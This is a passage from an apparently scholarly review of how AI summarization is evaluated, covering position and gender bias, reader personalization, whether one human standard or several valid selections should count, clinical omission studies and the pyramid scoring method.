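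*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) examined which passages models chose as evidence for their summaries. The models neglected the middle of long documents. A lack of useful material there probably doesn't explain this, because the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole text in every collection but one, where they drew more on the end. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the bias but made the evidence worse.

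*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found that the bias was stronger in the base versions of Llama 2 than in the versions trained for conversation, which suggests that the models acquire it when they first learn to predict text.

Position can also affect how accurately a model reports what it has selected. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found that most models were less accurate about documents in the middle than about the first and last. They also ranked the documents' importance by their similarity to a reference summary, then had GPT-4o summarize them with the most important ones in different positions. The next table shows the accuracy scores, in percent.

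| Collection | Original order random? | Original order | Most important first | Most important in the middle | Most important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | No | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | No | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | Yes | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | Yes | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | Yes | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Scores hardly changed on ArXiv and PubMed, even though reordering the sections of their research papers broke up a natural sequence. The largest changes were in collections whose order was random to begin with. Most collections have only about 100 examples, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but the 22-point gap for SummHay is too large to dismiss. Each SummHay input has 100 documents, and Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end when the input is very long.

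The problem was also hard to fix. GPT-4o often failed to follow an instruction to focus on the middle documents. More complex methods, such as summarizing each document separately and then merging the results, made the summaries less accurate.

Newer models are less sensitive to the position of the relevant document when they answer questions. In 2023, GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when that document was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five positions among 20 documents. For GPT-5.2, the best and worst positions differed by only 2.1 points in English. Results for two DeepSeek models varied less across positions when the models reasoned at length before answering.

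This is encouraging, but answering a question with one right answer takes less judgment than writing a summary. The results for Opus 4.6 show that order can still affect a recent model when it compares two options.

Studies of how much models rely on each source also conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) shuffled four to six pieces of evidence and found that the first piece still contributed 27 to 59 percent of the total in two smaller models. But in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), models relied about evenly on shuffled documents. When the prompt described the documents as ranked, they relied more on the first ones, which is sensible because a ranking is real information.

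Order can carry information within a single text too, so shuffling paragraphs is a fair test only when their order is arbitrary. *SumRank* (2026) notes that web pages tend to put key information at the start, while biomedical documents often place it deeper in the text. Shuffling a web page's paragraphs would remove a real clue about importance, so a change in the model's selection could be justified.

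Order can influence people too. Li and colleagues point out that research on position bias began with search engine users, who could be influenced by a result's position regardless of its content. A model with a similar bias might fall within the human range, but position would still be a poor reason for its choice, as it would be for a person's.

### When a shift is evidence of error

A model may select different content when it gets the same documents in a different order, even if the reader, purpose and length stay the same. If one selection serves the reader better, the other is a mistake. Identifying the mistake doesn't require a human reference, but someone still has to judge that one selection is better.

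If two selections are equally good, neither is a mistake, and the model may have chosen between them at random. To find out whether order affected the choice, we need to know how often the model changes its selection when the input stays the same. Suppose that in many trial reports, side effects (C) and study design (D) are equally useful, and there is room for only one. A model that chooses at random will make different choices on two attempts half the time, whether or not C and D swap places.

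Another model keeps whichever of C and D comes first 80 percent of the time. If the order stays the same, its two choices differ for 32 percent of the reports (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If C and D swap places, its choices differ for 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²). The increase of 36 percentage points is the effect of order.

If the reports always put the design first, 80 percent of this model's summaries will leave out the side effects. Readers' needs don't justify that omission, even though no single summary is wrong by itself.

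### Changing the patient's gender

A similar test changes a detail in the text that should not affect the selection. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took notes on the care needs of 617 older people from a London local authority and used Llama 3 to rewrite each note with the person's gender changed. Rickman kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and words. Rickman also excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific matters such as a mastectomy, because changing the gender would have changed the situation.

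Four models summarized both versions of each note at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Rickman counted words related to several themes. The table gives the totals for the two models from 2024, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
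| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used 5 to 10 percent more of these words for men, while Llama 3's totals differed by less than 1 percent. In one pair, Gemma's summary for the man listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid 19, but the summary for the woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma was also more likely to begin a woman's summary by describing the text instead of the person. Across all four models, Rickman found only 18 medical terms in the summaries that were not in the original notes. Gemma's summaries therefore differed mainly because they left out details about women rather than inventing details about men.

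A single pair of summaries proves little, because the models' settings allowed some random variation and two summaries of the same note would also have differed. But random variation should not consistently favour men across 617 notes, and the pattern also appeared in about 400 artificial notes. The statistical test for the themes may overstate the certainty, because it treats every word as independent even though one summary may repeat the same term.

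The result applies to particular models. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. Still, the problem seems common enough to justify testing each new model. In a systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias in various tasks found it.

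People can disagree about whether gender is relevant, and Rickman accepts that some summaries should differ because of it. Gemma gave less medical detail for women. A doctor might argue that a fall deserves more attention in an older woman because brittle bones are more common in women, but that would justify more detail. In harder cases, evaluators should decide whether an attribute is relevant before they see the results, or they could explain away any difference they find.

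Equal treatment does not show that a selection is good. A model that left out every diagnosis for both men and women would pass the test.

### Changing the reader

A selection should change when a new reader needs different information. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models In-Context Personalized Summarizers?*, devised a test of this called iCOPERNICUS. It uses data from 103 college students who chose news articles that interested them and then wrote their own headlines for 200 articles. The "summaries" in this test are therefore headlines. The model writes a headline for a particular reader, and the researchers check whether its headlines for different readers differ about as much as the readers' own. They then see whether the model does better with more information:

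1. examples of headlines that the reader wrote
2. the reader's history of opening and skipping articles
3. the same kinds of information about a second reader, to bring out the contrast

Patel and colleagues tested 17 versions of models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They report that only two, Orca 2 7B and Zephyr 7B β, passed all the tests. Adding example headlines helped ten versions and made seven worse, though most of the changes were small.

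The number of versions that passed depends on which prompts one compares. According to the paper, only three versions benefited from information about a second reader when the prompt also included histories and examples. But that count comes from comparing against prompts that already described two readers and lacked only the examples. The paper defines the comparison as being with the same prompt for one reader, and on that basis the published scores improved for nine versions.

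The test also kept the total prompt length fixed, so adding information about readers reduced the space for the article from 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text) to 1,100. Patel and colleagues argue that shorter articles should be easier to summarize, but the cuts may have removed what a reader most wanted to know. The failures are therefore weak evidence that the models could not use the information about readers.

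Passing would not prove much either, because the measure compares only how far apart the headlines are. In the drug trial, a model could swap the doctor's and the researcher's summaries, and they would still differ by the right amount.

Asking the readers avoids this problem. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), participants describe their expertise, research area and reason for reading, then ask a question from their own work. Two models each write one summary with this information and one without it, and the participant ranks all four. The study does not use agreement between participants as a sign of quality, because people with different backgrounds should disagree about the same summary.

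A reader's preference can still depend on something other than content. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), five people assessed three ways of tailoring meeting summaries, and one summary came first because of its presentation. The study also found that models sometimes made up information about the reader, which distorted what they selected. SCOPE, a method that tailors the summary using questions, reduced this problem.

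Models can also respond too much to details about the reader, as they did when Zhang, Liu and August asked which facts about a user were relevant to a request. A good test should therefore also vary details that ought to make no difference. A doctor's specialty may affect which side effects belong in a summary, but the doctor's favourite film should not.

Tailoring can also leave out information the reader needs. A patient who asks only about benefits, for example, may still need a warning about harms. *ReLay* (2026) scores personalized medical summaries, including some by GPT-5.2, on both safety and how well they fit the reader.

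### The two invented models under test

These tests can change how we see the two models in the drug trial example. Suppose we give the models the six content units as separate notes in arbitrary order, and they make the following selections. The results are invented, but assume the pattern holds across many trial reports.

| Stated reader | Order of C and D | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
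| None | D first | A, B, D | A, D, F |
| None, second attempt | D first | A, B, D | A, D, F |
| None | C first | A, B, C | A, D, F |
| Family doctor | D first | A, B, D | A, B, C |
| Researcher | D first | A, B, D | A, B, D |
| Patient deciding whether to take the drug | D first | A, B, D | A, B, F |

Model 1 matched the original panel much better than model 2 did. But model 1 keeps whichever of C and D comes first, whoever the reader is, so its match with one of the researchers was a coincidence. Model 2's choices are consistent for a given reader, and they change sensibly when the reader is a doctor or a researcher. When no reader is stated, it chooses ADF, which is unusual but would suit a pharmacologist.

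Model 2 still fails the patient, because it keeps the explanation of how the drug works and leaves out the side effects. Changing the order or the reader would not reveal this error, since the model might make the same selection in every order and it does respond to the patient, though poorly. Someone has to judge whether F is more useful than C to a person deciding whether to take the drug, or test how the summary affects patients' decisions.

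## One standard or many valid selections: the arguments

People may disagree about whether a patient needs to know a drug's side effects more than how the drug works. On one view, the person who needs the information sets the standard, and a selection that departs from their judgment is wrong. On the other, competent people differ for good reasons, and a model's choice can be as good as any of theirs. Most of this debate is about search results and sentence labels, but the arguments apply fairly well to summaries, because marking a document as relevant and keeping a fact in a summary are both decisions about what someone needs.

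### The person with the need decides

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) makes the clearest case for a single human standard. Soboroff works at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. For each search need, TREC collects the documents that the participating systems rank highest. The person who came up with the need then reads them and marks each as relevant or not, and these marks become the answer key.

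In a draft of the article, Soboroff explains why one person's judgment should count. Relevance depends on the searcher's entire state of mind, which changes during the search and can't be fully known by anyone else. Evaluators therefore ask a person and declare the answer to be the truth. A system's ranking predicts that person's answers, so returning a document the person finds useless is an error, even if the document looks sensible to others.

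So no system can score better than the key. Suppose the person marks three of ten documents as relevant and overlooks a fourth. A system that puts the three marked documents first gets a perfect score. A better system that puts the overlooked document at the top gets credit for only two of its first three. Soboroff proves the general result and concludes that "superhuman" scores on such tests are measurement error.

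Soboroff mainly objects to letting a language model write the answer key. No system can then score higher than that model, and a better model will score worse for finding relevant documents that the old one missed. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, also dispute a claim that models can fully replace TREC's human judges.

A single standard can still allow many right answers. Suppose three of ten documents are relevant, and a ranking is perfect if it puts those three before the others, in any order. Then 30,240 different rankings (3! × 7!) would get full marks. Different summaries can also tie for the best score under a single standard.

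The argument also shows only that a departure from the answer key must be scored as wrong, which doesn't make it wrong. Soboroff accepts that assessors make mistakes and that someone else with the same information need would judge differently. If the recorded judgment can be mistaken, the real standard must be the need, and a model's judgments could fit that need better than the recorded ones.

This may happen often. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) examines 94 passages that a model accepted and human annotators had marked as irrelevant, and concludes that the annotators were wrong about 89 of them. One query asked for a definition of axon terminals. The rejected passage said they lie at the end of an axon's branches and form synapses with other neurons. But the researchers who overruled the annotators were also guessing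 what the searcher wanted. Soboroff cites a study with contrary evidence, in which models seemed to accept irrelevant passages because they contained words from the query.

### Writing the standard down

Annotators who write reference summaries usually don't need the information themselves, so their instructions have to say what matters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation. In *prescriptive annotation*, annotators apply one belief, set out in detailed guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In *descriptive annotation*, they give their own views, and researchers treat the results as a survey. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its rules on hate speech, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

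To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
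| Prescriptive | Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave personal opinions did, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Without a detailed rule, people seem to rely on their own views even when they are trying to apply a shared standard. Vague instructions to summarizers probably have the same effect.

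The type of annotation also affects what a disagreement means. In prescriptive work, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and both are problems to fix. In descriptive work, the disagreement may be what the researcher wants to study, though it may also be a mistake.

High agreement under guidelines shows that people applied the same rule, but the rule may be bad. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they make people give answers they don't believe. In one of their examples, annotators had to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital on the basis of a sentence about her going elsewhere to escape it. Röttger and colleagues reasonably answer that critics can see a written rule and object to it,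 which is harder to do with an unwritten preference that most annotators share.

### The case for several right answers

Aroyo and Welty reject the assumption that every example has one correct interpretation. In their alternative, *crowd truth*, many people label each sentence and the whole distribution of answers is kept. In their experiments on medical sentences, the distribution stabilized at about 15 to 20 people per sentence.

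The distribution of answers shows which sentences are clear. When a sentence said that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose the same relation between the two. Another said that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, so DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. People disagreed about whether this sentence expressed any relation between antibiotics and typhus, because it is vague on that point. By the same logic, a model's omission of a fact is a warning sign if everyone else keeps that fact, but only weak evidence of error if half of all summarizers leave it out.

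Experts do not always set a better standard. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was true, even though the sentence did not express it. They also cite a study of a video archive in which only 14 percent of the tags that ordinary users searched for appeared in the professional cataloguers' vocabulary. The cataloguers evidently chose what to record without knowing much about what users would look for.

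Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this approach *perspectivism*. In its weak form, researchers collect many judgments but combine them into one label. In its strong form, they keep all the judgments throughout training and evaluation. Cabitza and colleagues point out that a majority label can misrepresent almost everyone who contributed to it. In a study where 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, none agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images.

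Radiology is an awkward example for strong perspectivism. A patient either has the condition or doesn't, so two radiologists who disagree about it cannot both be right. Their disagreement is a good reason to report uncertainty, not to accept both diagnoses. The case for perspectivism is stronger where the question is partly about what people want.

Plank accepts a single truth for questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird. For other questions, Plank considers the variation in people's answers useful information that models can learn from. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that human label variation is worth preserving for its own sake, even if it does not improve a model's performance. They write mainly about the data companies use to train models on human preferences. In one example, two people disagreed about whether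 an answer with five cocktail recipes should start with a friendly introduction. Neither was wrong, but a single label would record only one person's preference.

Xu and colleagues cite evidence that over 30 percent of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of these cases. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint after reviewing annotation research from 2020 to 2025, and call the pursuit of a single truth a "consensus trap".

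The argument from intrinsic value is based on respect for people whose views differ. It gives researchers a reason to keep the journalist's selection in the drug trial data, even though nobody else selected the funding. But a model's selection is not a person's view, so the argument doesn't support treating it as valid when no person would make it.

### How far each argument reaches

Soboroff's premise applies only to the reader who has the information need. At TREC, that reader is also the judge. But a freelance writer who summarizes a news story for a research project is standing in for other readers and has no special authority on what they need. Soboroff quotes a study by Thomas and colleagues in which a model judged search results more accurately than any third-party labeller, including staff. A model may therefore disagree with an annotator because its judgment is closer to the reader's.

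An evaluation can also avoid the ceiling if the judges did not write the reference summaries. Soboroff makes this exception for standardized tests, where the test takers did not write the answers. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* describes such a comparison, in which attending physicians rated edited summaries that either a model or a physician had drafted. They rated the model's summaries as more complete but slightly more likely to contain invented information, and found no reliable difference overall. If the physicians' summaries had been the answer key, the model would have received no credit for the extra facts in its summaries.

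Pluralism has a different weakness. If every mismatch between a model's selection and a person's counts as a difference in perspective, no omission is ever an error, since someone can always imagine a reader whom the summary would suit. Even people who accept faultless disagreement about taste should not accept it about a summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy, because the omission can harm the patient regardless of perspective.

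The main pluralists do not defend this position. Plank, Cabitza and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all distinguish variation from error, but they admit that nobody has a reliable way to tell the two apart. Cabitza and colleagues leave open when this can be done at all.

Aroyo and Welty set aside the least clear sentences, then label a worker as low quality if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with no other individual worker. This test catches careless workers, but it might also flag a single pharmacologist on a panel of family doctors.

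Popularity can be a very poor standard, as Soboroff and colleagues showed in a 2001 experiment. They replaced TREC's answer key with documents drawn at random from those the systems had retrieved, and the best systems then looked like the worst. Relevant documents tend to be found by many systems, so the random key mostly gave credit for popular choices, and the best systems lost credit for finding documents that the others had missed.

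### Omissions in hospital summaries

Clinical summaries are a good test of both positions because their purpose is fairly fixed and a missing fact can do harm. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, studied the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a hospital stay. They built a system that looks for omissions in three steps:

1. A small model learns from 3,500 past admissions which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tended to cover in their own summaries.
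2. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences that a clinician would be most likely to cover.
3. A language model checks which of these the new summary leaves out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized 25 admissions. For each admission, two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed the system's ten highest-ranked candidate omissions and ten from a second system, in which GPT-5-mini judged importance without learning from past summaries. The clinicians did not know which system had produced which candidate.

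| Verdict | Learned from clinicians | GPT-5-mini's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians: a meaningful omission | 71 | 17 |
| The clinicians disagreed | 70 | 66 |
| Both clinicians: not a meaningful omission | 109 | 167 |

In 24 of the 25 summaries, the system that learned from clinicians found at least one omission that both reviewers confirmed. It also found four times as many of these omissions as the system that relied on GPT-5-mini. Both results favour the human standard, because the purpose was clear, two qualified people independently confirmed the omissions, and thousands of earlier human choices helped to predict where they would see them.

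But the two clinicians still often disagreed. At least one of them considered 141 omissions meaningful, but both did so for only half of these. They agreed on 72 percent of the first system's candidates, with a kappa of 0.43. They agreed on 74 percent of the second system's candidates, but kappa was only about 0.2 because most of their agreement was on which candidates to reject.

The study design may have affected these verdicts. Neither reviewer had treated the patients, and each candidate came with a short explanation by a language model, which could have swayed the reviewers. The researchers included no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, to test how readily the reviewers said yes. The reviewers also did not have to say what they would cut to make room for a missing fact, so some of the confirmed omissions might be defensible in a summary with a strict word limit.

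Agreement between two experts may not settle a question. In a separate check, two clinicians and GPT-5-mini labelled 300 sentences by how fully a human-written summary covered them. In 58 cases, the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model. A third annotator, working blind, sided with the model in 26 of them. These cases were probably difficult, and the labels measured only coverage, not importance.

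Using more reviewers does not solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) had 31 clinicians check summaries of 30 discharge letters. Missing information was the most common fault, at about 16 percent of all answers about content, but the clinicians agreed little about it (Fleiss's kappa was 0.20). Some of the disagreement came from the prompt's vague instruction to "show temporary medication", which the clinicians interpreted differently. General practitioners and hospital specialists did not differ reliably in their overall scores, so there is little sign that different professional needs caused the disagreement, although the two groups may still have differed about particular facts.

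Grading omissions by severity helps separate errors from free choices. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a rubric that does this for clinical notes. A note fails if it omits even one critical detail. Supporting details strengthen the record, but omitting one is unlikely to change immediate care, and such omissions usually count only if there are several. Omitting peripheral details carries no penalty.

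In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, two experts graded reports that Llama 3.3 had written from transcripts. They found moderate omissions, such as drug use around the time symptoms began, in 0.8 percent of reports. Another 1.0 percent had minor omissions, such as details of how often something happened, and no report left out a safety concern. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compares answers from models and experts about cancer research papers. When models left out findings that experts had included, the omissions were mostly minor and reflected a different focus, but omissions about methodology were more serious.

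A severity rule can combine a single standard with several valid selections. Suppose a summary of the invented drug trial, written for family doctors, must include the main result (A) and the side effects (C), while everything else is peripheral. Four of the 20 possible selections then pass: ABC, ACD, ACE and ACF. Model 1's original choice, ABD, fails. One of the researchers made the same choice, which also fails, but was not working under this rule. Doctors could still disagree about whether the side effects are critical, but their disagreement would be about what might happen to patients, which evidence can help settle.

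### When each position is stronger

A single standard is better when the reader is known and can judge the summary, or when someone responsible for the outcome has written down what the summary must contain and leaving that out could do harm. A model that departs from such a standard has made an error unless someone can show that the standard is wrong. An outside annotator's reference has much less authority, especially if the instructions didn't say who the reader was.

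The case for many valid selections is stronger when the writer can't identify who will read the summary, or when the instructions leave a choice open and none of the options would hurt the reader. It is stronger still if people stand by their choices after seeing what they left out. A model's unusual selection needs the same kind of support, either from actual readers who find it useful or from competent people who would choose it for a stated purpose.

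Neither position works well when one expert considers an omission serious and another considers it harmless. In such cases it is usually safer to include the fact, because leaving it out could affect treatment, while an unnecessary sentence takes only a few seconds to read. In the study by Lin and colleagues, adding every omitted fact on which the two clinicians disagreed would have lengthened each of the first system's summaries by about three sentences.

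## Scoring summaries when several selections are valid

An evaluation with one reference summary gives high scores to summaries that resemble it. If several selections are valid, the score depends partly on whose summary the evaluators happened to collect.

*References Matter* (2025) measured how much the choice of reference summary affects the ranking of summarizing systems. It used three collections with several human-written summaries, or references, for each text. SummEval has 100 news articles with 11 references each, GUMSum has 48 texts from 12 genres with five each, and DUC 2004 has 489 news articles, mostly with four references of at most 75 characters. The researchers drew one reference at random for each text, scored every system against those references and ranked the systems. They repeated this 100 times and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the rankings. At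 a tau of 0.5, two rankings put about a quarter of system pairs in opposite orders.

The results depend on how the scoring method compares two texts. ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and word sequences. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore and BLEURT use neural networks to compare meanings, and BLEURT's network was trained on human ratings. The table gives the average tau with one reference per text.

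| Method | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC 2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On SummEval, BLEU would rank about three in ten pairs of systems in opposite orders depending on which of two equally reasonable sets of references it used. ROUGE is only somewhat better, though 79 percent of recent summarization papers in the researchers' survey used it. With several references, ROUGE can use either the best match or the average. Using the best match, it needed five to ten references on SummEval to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

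The GUMSum figures are less certain. With four systems, swapping one pair changes tau by a third. The researchers also calculated both best-match and average ROUGE-2, which should be identical when there is only one reference. The results for GUMSum were 0.35 and 0.42, so a gap of that size can arise by chance.

The choice of reference matters even more for a single text. The researchers scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text. On SummEval, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for an article differed by about 35 points on average, compared with less than 20 points among the systems' summaries. So a low score on one article is poor evidence that a model left out something important, because a competent person could score just as low.

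A stable ranking can also be wrong. Three master's students rated the GUMSum summaries, and their ratings had little or no correlation with any of the automatic scores, including BLEURT's. Adding references did not strengthen the correlation. This may be partly because the summaries differed little in quality. The models' average ratings for relevance ranged only from 4.07 to 4.26 out of 5, and the human summaries averaged 4.22.

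### Why rankings of search systems are steadier

Ellen Voorhees of NIST found at TREC that rankings of search systems, by contrast, hardly change when different people judge the documents. One likely reason is that a search assessor can mark any number of documents as relevant, while someone writing a reference summary has to leave out facts that are almost as important as the ones included. If a doctor thinks side effects and study design are almost equally useful but has room for only one, a system gets no credit for including the other. Two writers can also express the same fact in different words, whereas search assessors judge the same documents. The greater stability of METEOR and BLEURT on SummEval suggests that wording accounts for part of the problem.

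The stability of a ranking also depends on how far apart the systems are and how many texts are scored. *References Matter* suggests that rankings on DUC were stable because the summaries were so short. But the four models' ROUGE-1 scores also spanned 10 points on DUC, compared with less than 4 on GUMSum, and systems with very different scores seldom change order. A comparison of many search systems, some much better than others, would have the same advantage. DUC also has ten times as many texts as GUMSum, which makes the random error in an average score about a third as large. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

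### Counting how many people chose each unit

The *pyramid method* scores a summary against several people's choices at once. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, describe how it works:

1. Several people summarize the same text.
2. Annotators identify the content units in these summaries and give each unit a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it.
3. Annotators find the units in the new summary and add up their weights. A unit that no person included has a weight of 0.
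4. They divide this total by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

In symbols, the score is P = D / Max, with

D = Σ i × Dᵢ

Max = Σ i × |Tᵢ| (for every i above j) + j × (X − Σ |Tᵢ|) (for every i above j)

Dᵢ is the number of units in the summary with weight i, |Tᵢ| is the total number of units with that weight, and X is the number of units in the summary. The best possible summary of that size contains the X units with the highest weights, and j is the lowest weight among them.

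In the invented drug trial, the weights are 5 for A (the main result), 4 for B (the patients), 3 for C (the side effects), 2 for D (the study design), 1 for E (the funding) and 0 for F (how the drug works). The best three units, A, B and C, total 12. Model 1 chose ABD and scores 11/12, while model 2 chose ADF and scores 7/12.

The next table compares these scores with the share of units each selection has in common with the majority's choice. The last two columns show what happens if a researcher who chose ABD replaces one of the doctors.

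| Selection | Match with majority | Pyramid score | Match, new panel | Pyramid score, new panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| ABD (model 1) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ACD | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| ABE | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| ADF (model 2) | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Replacing one person changes three of the match scores by a third but changes no pyramid score by more than a twelfth. The pyramid score also distinguishes ABD from ABE, which score the same when compared only with the majority's choice.

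To compare the models with people fairly, we have to remove each person's selection from the weights before scoring that person, much as the Alternative Annotator Test leaves out one person at a time. The five people then average 0.84. Model 1 averages 0.92 and model 2 averages 0.59 against the same sets of four references.

### How many references are enough

Nenkova and colleagues tested the method on three sets of about ten news articles. Each set had ten human summaries of 100 words. They scored pairs of these summaries, first with nine references and then with fewer, and treated the nine-reference result as correct. They counted two summaries as equally informative if their scores differed by less than 0.06, which is about how much a score changes with a different annotator.

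| References | Wrong verdict, all pairs | Better summary scored lower, pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 18% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

A summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 when only one reference was used. With five references, most of the remaining errors were failures to notice a difference. Nenkova and colleagues concluded that four or five references best balance effort and stability.

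The test is somewhat lenient because the smaller sets of references came from the same ten people as the full set. It shows how quickly scores stabilize as references are added for one group of writers, NIST's summarizers and students with strong verbal skills. References from a group with different interests might have led to different scores.

The factoid studies estimated that 20 to 30 references were necessary. Nenkova and colleagues reply that those studies required a stable order even among summaries with nearly equal scores. Suppose six systems score from 0.64 to 0.69 with each of two sets of references, but the second set exactly reverses their order. The rank correlation is −1, but all six count as equally good under the 0.06 rule with either set.

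This is a good reply for ranking systems, but it is less convincing for judging whether a particular omission was an error. In a summary of 20 units with a best possible total of 60, replacing a unit of weight 4 with one of weight 1 lowers the score by only 0.05. The rule would treat the two summaries as equally informative, even if the missing unit was a warning about side effects.

Annotators also have to recognize the units in a new summary. In a 2005 evaluation, pairs of untrained annotators independently marked 27 summaries for each of six topics. Their agreement on which units appeared (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. Their scores were more consistent, correlating at 0.76 to 0.92, because errors on individual units partly cancel out. Another version of the score divides by the best total for a summary of average human length. Annotators' scores correlated slightly better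 with this version, in part because they no longer had to decide how to divide content that no reference contained.

A later method, QAPyramid, makes the units finer and more uniform by breaking reference summaries into question–answer pairs, such as who accused whom and when. This should reduce disagreement about where one unit ends and another begins, but it does not affect how important each unit is.

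In 2005, the pyramid method did not clearly beat ROUGE at predicting two NIST assessors' ratings of how well each summary answered its question. Across 25 systems, length-adjusted pyramid scores correlated with the two assessors' ratings at 0.81 and 0.90, while ROUGE-2 scores correlated at 0.92 and 0.88. The advantage of the pyramid method is that it identifies the units a summary left out, so someone can then ask whether the reader needed them.

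### When the important fact is unpopular

A unit's weight measures how many people chose it, which can differ from how much it matters. Suppose that E in the drug trial is a patient's death, reported in a footnote that the journalist noticed and the other four people missed. The weights do not change, so ABE, which mentions the death, still scores 10/12, while ABC, which omits it, scores 12/12.

Nenkova and colleagues state that the weights assume the writers are equally capable and good at summarizing. One reply to the objection is therefore that the method was not meant for a panel in which one person knows far more than the rest. A single reference would often do worse. If we chose one of the five people's summaries at random as the reference, it would have an 80 percent chance of omitting the death altogether.

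Another reply is that the formula can use other weights. Evaluators could tell the other four people about the death and let them revise their selections. If all four then included it, its weight would rise from 1 to 5. Evaluators could also make some units compulsory, as a severity rule does. Question-answering evaluations similarly mark each fact as vital or merely acceptable, although Nenkova and colleagues point out that people can disagree about those labels too. The objection is therefore strong against using raw counts to decide what a reader needs, but it doesn't justify returning to a single reference.

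Counting units separately has a further problem, which better-informed writers would not solve. Suppose three doctors choose ABC and three pharmacologists choose ADF. A has a weight of 6, and B, C, D and F each have a weight of 3. Any summary with A and two of the others gets a perfect score, so six selections tie for best, though people chose only two of them. One of the other four, ABD, lacks the side effects that the doctors wanted and the mechanism that the pharmacologists wanted. Nenkova and colleagues consider it a strength that their method predicts good summaries nobody has written. It probably is a strength for a uniform group of readers, but evaluators should build a separate pyramid for each kind of reader when the group is mixed.

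### When a rater would accept several answers

Because human scoring is expensive, many evaluators now have a language model judge the summaries. They usually check the model by having several people rate the same items, combining the ratings into one label per item, and measuring how often the model agrees with that label. This treats each item as having one correct rating, much as scoring against a single reference treats each text as having one correct summary.

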